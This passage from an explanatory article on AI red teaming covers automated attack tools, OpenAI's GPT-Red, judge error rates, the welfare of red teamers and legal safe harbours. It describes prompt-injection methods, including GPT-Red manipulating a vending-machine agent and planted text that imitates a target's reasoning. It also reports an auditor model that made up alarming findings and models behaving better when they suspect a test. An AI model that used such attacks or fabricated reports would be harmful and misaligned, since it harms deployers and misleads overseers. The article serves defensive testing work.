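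The attacking model then works in a loop. It sends an input, reads the reply and any actions the agent took, and revises its attempt until it succeeds or runs out of tries. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an attacker that typically needed two to five rounds to succeed against agents in simulated customer-management work. No single type of attack worked best everywhere, so a tool needs several.

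Each revision involves working out why the last attempt failed and writing a better one. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of dividing these tasks. Asking the session that had just been attacked why the attack failed, and having a separate model write the next attempt, succeeded 63.2% of the time, much more often than the alternatives. The retailer can question its own agent this way, but a thief who can only send emails can't, so the retailer has an advantage in finding weaknesses first.

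After each attempt, a judge decides whether the attack worked. For the retailer, the judge can often be an ordinary program that checks the payment log for a refund nobody was owed. If success depends on what a reply means, the tool usually uses an LLM judge, which is a language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the attack succeeded.

The last part is a log of every input, reply, action and verdict, with the model version and settings. Without it, the engineer couldn't reproduce a finding or tell whether a night without successful attacks meant that the agent had resisted them or that the tool had crashed.

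### Four open-source tools

The four tools below are free but test different things. Details of the first three come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which compares 16 products.

| Tool | Main purpose | Maintainer | Licence | Latest version found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Scanning a model for jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leaks | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.17.1, October 2026 |
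| PyRIT | Scripting attacks that run over several messages | Microsoft | MIT | 1.1.0, September 2026 |
| promptfoo | Testing an application or agent after each change | OpenAI | MIT | 0.125.1, October 2026 |
| Petri | Looking for deception, flattery and help with harmful requests | Meridian Labs, a nonprofit | Open source | 3.0, May 2026 |

garak suits a company that has to choose or check a model. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, introduces it with the example of a team that has just launched an internal chatbot on a model with downloadable weights. The retailer might run garak before it changes supplier, but promptfoo fits its daily work better because promptfoo attacks the finished application. The free edition allows 10,000 probes a month. The retailer's two-week exercise used 7,200 emails before any retests, so two such exercises in a month would exceed the limit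 if each email counts as a probe.

PyRIT takes more programming. It would appeal to the retailer mainly because the engineer could use it to test attacks spread over several emails, which the exercise left out.

Petri is more an alignment tool than a security tool. An auditor model holds long conversations with the target model in invented situations and looks for misbehaviour. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Models may behave better when they suspect a test, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced changes to make the situations more realistic. It also added 70 scenarios. Version 3.0 lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately.

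Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs in May 2026 so that the tool would be independent of any AI laboratory and, according to Anthropic, so that other companies would see its results as neutral.

### OpenAI's purchase of promptfoo

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy the company behind the red-teaming tool Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents in businesses. The company had 23 staff, but more than 350,000 developers had used the tool. Its website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among the users, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. OpenAI did not disclose the price.

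The sale creates a conflict of interest because companies use promptfoo to compare models, including some that OpenAI sells. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would stay open source and continue to support "a diverse range of providers and models".

Both promises appear to have held so far. On 16 March Promptfoo announced that it had joined OpenAI and would keep the MIT licence. Later releases added support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the product tracker AppSec Santa. Developers were still updating the public code in November.

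OpenAI now also sells large companies a managed service called OpenAI Red Teaming. Its developer documentation, *Red teaming*, recommends promptfoo to people who want an open-source tool. One risk is that new features will reach paying customers first. promptfoo's MIT licence allows anyone to copy the existing code and develop it separately, though without OpenAI's staff.

Other independent testing firms are finding buyers. Agent Security Index reports that the security company CrowdStrike agreed on 3 November to buy Dreadnode, which makes red-teaming software, although the deal had not closed a week later. A company that chooses a tool for its neutrality should check once a year who owns it.

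### People and machines on the Crucible challenges

Dreadnode also runs Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of Crucible's language-model challenges, made between February 2024 and March 2025. The researchers all worked at Dreadnode, which had a commercial interest in automation.

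Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least part of their work on it, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand. Few users automated. Mulla and colleagues put the share of users at 5.2% in some places and 3% to 5% in others. The 5.2% figure matches a different quantity, the share of user-challenge pairs that involved automation (347 of about 6,630).

Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, but often very few people had used it. On one hard challenge, the success rate was 75% with automation and 8% without it, but only about four of the 87 users had automated.

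People who solved puzzles by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for those who used programs. Mulla and colleagues describe solving by hand as 5.2 times faster, though these medians give a ratio of nearly eight. They also point out that the comparison is biased, because people don't write programs for puzzles they can solve in two minutes.

Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation is best at systematic search and that people sometimes do better when a problem calls for creativity. One automated session got a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. In another case, a person needed only 12 attempts to extract a secret by presenting the request as a riddle. The solving times for each type of task are less reliable. For instance, the paper gives a typical manual time for the database challenge, but its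 own results show nobody solved it by hand.

The gap of 22 percentage points doesn't measure how much a script would have helped the other users. People who can automate an attack probably know more to begin with, and they averaged 472.5 attempts per automated session, compared with 8 per manual one. The sorting method also widened the gap. The researchers began by labelling every session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so a visitor who gave up after three tries counted as a manual failure.

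Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human ideas with automated search. In their data, users who combined the two solved 63.1% of challenges, while those who only automated solved 76.9%. Some of the first group may have started automating because they had failed to solve the challenge by hand, so the figures don't show which approach is better.

### Developers' own automated attackers

Newer results favour machines more strongly. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which frontier models, working alone, solved up to 61% of 70 red-teaming challenges. On the difficult challenges, they were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators.

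In July 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-Red, a model trained specifically to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training by self-play, in which GPT-Red was rewarded for breaking a group of defending models, and the defenders for resisting the attacks and finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks.

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on a copy of the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues had run, using scenarios it had not been trained on. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Their resources were unequal, since GPT-Red's training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of that kind, while the people in the original contest had 13 models to attack. Still, a developer mainly wants to know how many weaknesses each method finds in practice, and by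 that measure GPT-Red did much better.

Another test resembled the retailer's situation. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, and a simulated copy to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

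Automated red teamers can now find new attacks that work, though OpenAI had earlier written that they often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that didn't work. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of prompt injection, in which the planted text imitates the target's own reasoning. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, on which the same class works less than 10% of the time.

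OpenAI won't release GPT-Red because criminals could use it too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that the company considers the tool too effective to release. The retailer therefore has to use weaker tools, though it benefits indirectly if it buys a model that GPT-Red helped to train.

OpenAI still uses human and outside red teamers. According to gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, a reposted summary, the company acknowledges that it still needs people for attacks that use images or take several turns. If so, automated tools have the clearest advantage where the goal is fixed, the tool can measure success and failed attempts have little consequence.

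### 590 flags, 95 of them real

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 attempts on a target and 100 of them really succeed. An LLM judge catches 95% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures:

- 100 × 0.95 = 95 real successes flagged
- 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 failures flagged
- 95 + 495 = 590 flags in total

Only 16% of the flags are real. A person needs 29.5 hours to review all the flags at three minutes each, which costs about $3,000 at $100 an hour. The judge still saves a lot of work, since reading all 10,000 attempts would take 500 hours.

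The flags become less useful as the target gets safer. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, equivalent to five successes in 10,000 attempts. The table shows what the same judge would return at different success rates.

| Real successes in 10,000 attempts | Total flags | Share of flags that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 68% | 70 hours |
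| 100 | 590 | 16% | 29.5 hours |
| 5 | About 505 | 1% | 25 hours |

With the safest target, a reviewer would spend more than three working days checking about 500 false alarms to find five real successes. Tired reviewers may start dismissing flags without reading them properly.

Published accuracy figures for LLM judges can mislead when successful attacks are rare. In tests of *SIRAJ* (2025), an automated attacker for agents, an LLM judge agreed with human labels in 94 of 100 sampled cases, which is a good result. But if only 100 of 10,000 attempts succeeded, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with people 99% of the time while missing every success. Judges can also disagree with each other. When Mulla and colleagues used two models to identify automated Crucible sessions, one identified 580 and the other 881.

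The easiest improvement is to replace the LLM judge wherever a program can check the result. The engineer can use the retailer's payment log to check whether money moved, so nobody needs to read 495 conversations in which it didn't. Where the retailer does need an LLM judge, lowering the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% would cut the number of flagged conversations to 194 and the review time to under ten hours, but a stricter judge will usually miss more successful attacks. The engineer can also group nearly identical attacks and review one from each group.

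The judge in the example also misses five real successes among the 9,410 attempts it didn't flag. Reading a random 300 of those attempts would have only about a 15% chance of finding any of the five. It's better to test the judge beforehand on 100 attacks known to have worked. If it catches 95, its true detection rate is probably between 89% and 98%.

### What stays with people

Automated tools can write attack variations, send them hundreds of times, rerun old attacks after each change to the system and do the first review of the results. The evidence supports giving them most of this work and keeping people in charge of four other tasks, although the case is stronger for some of those four than for others.

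**Choosing threats.** GPT-Red's training scenarios each had a threat model specifying what the attacker controlled and what counted as success. Someone had to decide which scenarios were worth building. At the retailer, a tool set up to look for undeserved refunds would not report that the agent gives customers wrong advice about their right to return goods.

**Judging harm in context.** The same reply containing a customer's address is harmless if it goes to her and dangerous if it goes to a stalker. The collections of prompts that tools start from also define harm differently. Of the four well-known collections that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare, one relies on what human raters considered harmful, another on whether a reply breaks the model's safety rules, and a third on a fixed list of categories such as violence and self-harm. Most such collections are in English. An LLM judge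 built around one of them uses its definition of harm, so a company has to decide which definition suits its customers.

**Finding new kinds of failure.** This is the least certain of the four to remain human work, because GPT-Red found a new class of attack. But that attack was a new way to achieve prompt injection, the goal its training rewarded. Testers of GPT-4o noticed the model imitating users' voices, a behaviour OpenAI had no policy for at the time. People still seem better at recognising problems that nobody has told them to look for, though no study described here measures this directly.

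**Checking the tools.** A faulty automated attacker can make a target look safe. *RedCodeAgent* (2025), which describes an automated attacker for coding agents, reports an experiment that changed only the model running the attacks. One model made formatting errors in 36% of its tool calls and succeeded in 58% of the tests. Another almost never made those errors and succeeded in 72%, so testing with only the first model would have underestimated the danger.

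Automated tools can also report problems that don't exist. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded it for how worrying its findings looked, it learned to make up alarming ones. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, but they also had to include harmless targets in the training to keep false accusations rare.

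The retailer can use that idea by running its automated tool on the repaired copy of the agent. If the tool still reports address leaks, either the repair has failed or the judge is wrong, and the retailer can tell which from the logs.

### How the job changes

OpenAI's job posting for an automated red teaming researcher shows how one frontier developer divides work between people and automated tools. The researcher agrees on threat models with specialists in hacking, biology and loss of control, decides which targets come first, and designs evaluations that are "hard to fool". Other teams must be able to act on the findings, so the researcher also helps decide what to fix first. OpenAI wants someone happy to turn down work that would do little to reduce risk. It lists experience in security, red teaming or adversarial machine learning only as "nice to have".

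This is one posting from a company with unusual resources, so it can't show how most red teamers spend their time. The retailer's engineer will still write some attacks by hand. But if a tool makes 10,000 attempts a month and its judge is no better than the one in the example, just reviewing the flagged attempts will take most of a working week each month. Unless the engineer's manager allows for that time, nobody will read the findings.

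Automation may also make the job harder to learn. Trying variations by hand and reading hundreds of replies is dull, but it teaches beginners how models fail. An employer that automates all of this work could have new testers review what the tool flags alongside an experienced colleague and reproduce a few attacks by hand.

More capable models will probably take over more of the work. The RedCodeAgent results suggest that automated attackers improve along with the models they run on, without any new method. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes an agent that organises the whole test while a human operator sets the strategy. Models may also take over repairs. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to avoid ten categories of misbehaviour, such as privacy violations. For all ten, it found fixes that improved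 benchmark results without making the models less capable.

Claude's measure of success in that work was a set of public benchmarks. If machines also attack, repair and retest a product against a single measure, a mistake in that measure can go unnoticed at every step. The retailer can guard against this by keeping a few dozen attacks out of its automated tests and having someone run them by hand before each major change.

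## Protecting red teamers from psychological and legal harm

Even with automated tools, people write some of the attacks and read some of the replies. This work can distress them, and they can also lose an account or, in the worst case, be sued or prosecuted. The retailer's engineer faces little risk of any of this, because attempts at refund fraud are dull to read and the retailer has given written permission. People who test models for racism, terrorism or sexual abuse face more risk, as does anyone who works without a contract.

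### The strain of playing the abuser

Unlike a content moderator, who reads racist posts that other people wrote, a red teamer may have to write as a racist until the model produces racist text, record the output, and start again. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor". They think it carries a particular risk of moral injury, which is guilt or shame about acting against one's own values. Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not fully protect testers. In a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner, and even those who communicated with the learner only by text showed physical signs of stress.

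Pendse and colleagues look to four other occupations for ways to protect red teamers. Some actors who played patients for medical students developed symptoms like those they had acted out, so actors use "de-roling" routines to separate themselves from a part. A red teamer who works from home could similarly attack models only from a separate computer profile. War photographers treat exposure like a dose of radiation and learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines. Managers can vary social workers' caseloads to prevent exhaustion, and content moderators rely heavily on talking to each other.

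These are sensible ideas, but Pendse and colleagues did not test any of them on red teamers. Some of their comparisons are also weak. For example, they cite studies of soldiers who had killed people, whereas a red teamer's victim is imaginary.

### Measured effects on red teamers

The clearest measurements come from a South Korean study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities, a group many Koreans look down on. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express that prejudice, and judged 52 of their 82 attacks successful.

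Participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply during the task. The average rise in distress was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which counts as a large effect. Their self-esteem did not change measurably, but afterward they thought other people valued their group less. Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a feeling of shame. Yet 14 of the 20 participants wanted more time, and many felt they were protecting others like themselves.

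The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from thinking about discrimination for 45 minutes or doing a hard task. It also measured participants only on the day of the task. Kim and colleagues had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and nobody later reported lasting distress. Most red teamers don't attack stereotypes about themselves, so the effect on them may be smaller, though many do this work for far longer than 45 minutes.

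Evidence about longer exposure comes mostly from content moderators. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores et al., 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or generate harmful content, but only nine of them did red-teaming. Across the whole group, people with more hours of exposure tended to sleep worse. Weekly hours accounted for about 13% of the variation in sleep quality (r = 0.36), and unbroken hours in a day for about 18% (r = 0.43). The red teamers had a median of 15 hours of exposure a week, in stretches of about an hour and a half. In separate interviews, one red teamer described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk. Some workers felt worse about themselves as they got better at breaking a model.

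Red teaming doesn't always harm the people who do it. Pendse and colleagues note that red teamers in an early Anthropic project felt positive about their tasks. The studies show that some red teamers suffer, but no one has surveyed enough of them to say how many.

### Protections for staff and contractors

| Measure | In practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Describe the material before people agree, and pay in full anyone who stops | Kim and colleagues did both; one of 20 stopped early |
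| Rotation | Mix distressing topics with other projects | Borrowed from advice for social workers |
| Exposure limits | Keep sessions short; blur images and mute sound | The sleep correlations, mostly from moderators and labellers |
| Debriefing | Pay for time to talk with colleagues after a session | Borrowed from actors and moderators |
| Counselling | Pay for a counsellor who is independent of the employer | Mixed, and from moderators |
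| Cover for contractors | Offer the same help, and continue it after the project ends | Studies in which contract moderators lacked health benefits |

In one study that Pendse and colleagues cite, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, and so were those with access to mental health services, but those who used the services were not significantly less distressed. The most distressed people are probably the most likely to seek counselling, so this doesn't show that counselling fails. In the *AURA* survey, everyone had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it.

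Employers can misread low use of counselling. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who concluded that a red-teaming event was safe because nobody visited the therapists on call. People may stay away because they fear their employer will find out, or because a counsellor doesn't understand the work. Monitoring testers' moods could catch problems earlier, but it can also turn into surveillance. A company could reasonably ask an outside counsellor to report only how many people used the service.

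Most of the firms in *Organization Matters* offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said the company expected staff to look after their own mental health. Rotation can also just shift the strain to other people, as it did at the company that moved pornography testing from men to women. Members of a group may be the best at noticing when a model's output insults that group, but they should not have to test for such insults every week.

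The cost of basic protection is modest. Suppose a team does 30 hours of distressing work a week in 90-minute sessions. A paid half-hour debriefing after each of the 20 sessions would add ten hours a week, or $1,000 at $100 an hour. If four people split the work evenly, each would be exposed for seven and a half hours a week, half the median in the survey.

A bounty platform can warn participants about the material, let them choose topics and pay for counselling. Testers who work alone have to set their own time limits and find someone to talk to. They can also start from existing prompts. One red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that a prepared list of prompts was reassuring because somebody else had written it.

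### How good-faith testing can break the rules

Most people who test a commercial model need an account, and the terms of service usually forbid red teaming. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at four companies. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted images. Replacing accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked email addresses and credit cards.

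In the United States, a company might also sue a red teamer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. A developer could argue that a jailbreak exceeds authorised access, although how the law applies to attacks on models is complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a developer might claim that its safeguards are such measures. Violating either law can also lead to criminal charges.

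The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to CyberScoop. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover someone who gets a chatbot to produce racist abuse, because that may not count as a security flaw.

Researchers can avoid the risk of account suspension by downloading a model's weights and testing it on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason so much independent research used Meta's Llama models. But researchers can't test a commercial product's filters this way, and illegal material is still illegal when the testing is private.

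### Material that is illegal to create

Sexual images of children pose the clearest legal risk. In many countries it is a crime to make or possess them, even to test a filter. The developer's permission is no defence, because a developer can't waive criminal law.

Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reported that the US had no federal legal protection for companies or researchers who test whether models can generate this material. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, argues that the law doesn't properly distinguish testers from malicious users, which deters companies from testing. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her article.

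Britain has begun to change its law. The House of Lords heard that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy from testing" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained that the government's proposed defence for authorised testers also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). The Crime and Policing Bill became law on 29 April 2026.

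According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers can now permit relevant organisations to possess image generators made to produce child sexual abuse images, for purposes such as testing. The Act gives no general permission to researchers. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, adds that only some of the Act's provisions came into force on 29 June. Testers need to confirm that the defence for authorised testing is in force and that their organisation is authorised. Anyone without authorisation should not try to generate such images, even to prove that a safeguard fails.

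### Safe harbours from 2024 to 2026

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action or restrict accounts when people test in good faith within stated rules. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to offer both a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would rule out lawsuits under hacking and copyright law and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. The technical one would protect researchers' accounts and let researchers appeal mistaken suspensions. In return, researchers would stay within scope, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly, and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days.

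Some companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered conventional security flaws. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which made their promises much less reassuring. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. In June 2024, three of the researchers presented the idea to US policymakers in a memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*.

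Company policies still had large gaps the following year. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no established policy for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Policies excluded jailbreaks and false answers more often than any other problems. An exclusion may mean only that the company won't pay for a report, but testers can't assume that the safe harbour covers work on excluded problems.

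In January, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a set of standard terms that organisations can use to authorise AI testing and protect the testers. HackerOne's business is running bug bounties, so it gains if more companies invite testing. Standard terms are still useful, because a tester can learn them once instead of interpreting a new policy for every product, but they don't bind a company that hasn't adopted them. In its general guidance, HackerOne says that research for extortion is not in good faith and advises people to ask before doing anything borderline.

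### Would open permission shelter abuse?

A developer can object that criminals would claim to be researchers. Someone trying to get weapon instructions from a model sends much the same messages as someone testing whether the model will provide them. Anthropic had this problem when it reviewed unfiltered chats from its contractors and employees, because a high-risk flag didn't show whether the person was just doing their job.

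Longpre and colleagues propose two solutions. The first is to judge people's conduct afterwards. The promise would protect only those who could show they had followed the rules, so a company could still suspend a suspicious account and reinstate it on appeal. The second is to let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, give them traceable access keys, and take responsibility for any misuse of those keys.

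Judging red teamers' conduct afterwards works well for tests of bias or insults, where one more bad answer does little damage. It works poorly for tests involving biological weapons, because a later review can't undo a dangerous answer. Approval in advance makes more sense there, and OpenAI's biology bounty already requires an application. But a company might accept only friendly institutions as partners, so somebody independent should help choose them.

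Reviewing appeals need not cost much. If a developer suspends 1,000 accounts a month for attempted jailbreaks and 200 people appeal, spending half an hour on each appeal would take 100 hours and cost $10,000 at $100 an hour.

### What to have in writing before starting

A freelancer hired to test the retailer's agent should have all of these terms in the contract. People who test without a contract can look for the legal terms in the company's disclosure policy, save a dated copy, and set their own limits for the rest.

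- **Permission:** who authorises the test, and confirmation that the model's developer also agrees if the product uses another company's model.
- **Scope:** the systems, accounts, methods and dates covered, and anything off limits.
- **Legal protection:** a promise not to sue under hacking or copyright law, a waiver of conflicting terms of service, and a fair way to settle disputes about good faith.
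- **Claims by others:** who pays for a lawyer if a third party sues or the police investigate.
- **Accounts:** a named contact, and a deadline for restoring an account suspended by mistake.
- **Illegal material:** what the tester must never try to generate, and whom to call if it appears anyway.
- **Personal data:** an instruction to stop, report the exposure and delete any copies, unless the law requires otherwise.
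- **Content:** a frank description of the material, with the right to refuse a topic or stop without losing pay.
- **Exposure:** a limit on hours per day and per week, with paid breaks and debriefings.
- **Counselling:** who provides it, who pays, how long it lasts after the contract ends, and what the employer can learn about its use.
- **Confidentiality:** freedom to discuss the work's effects with a doctor, counsellor, lawyer or fellow tester, and a date after which the tester may publish findings.
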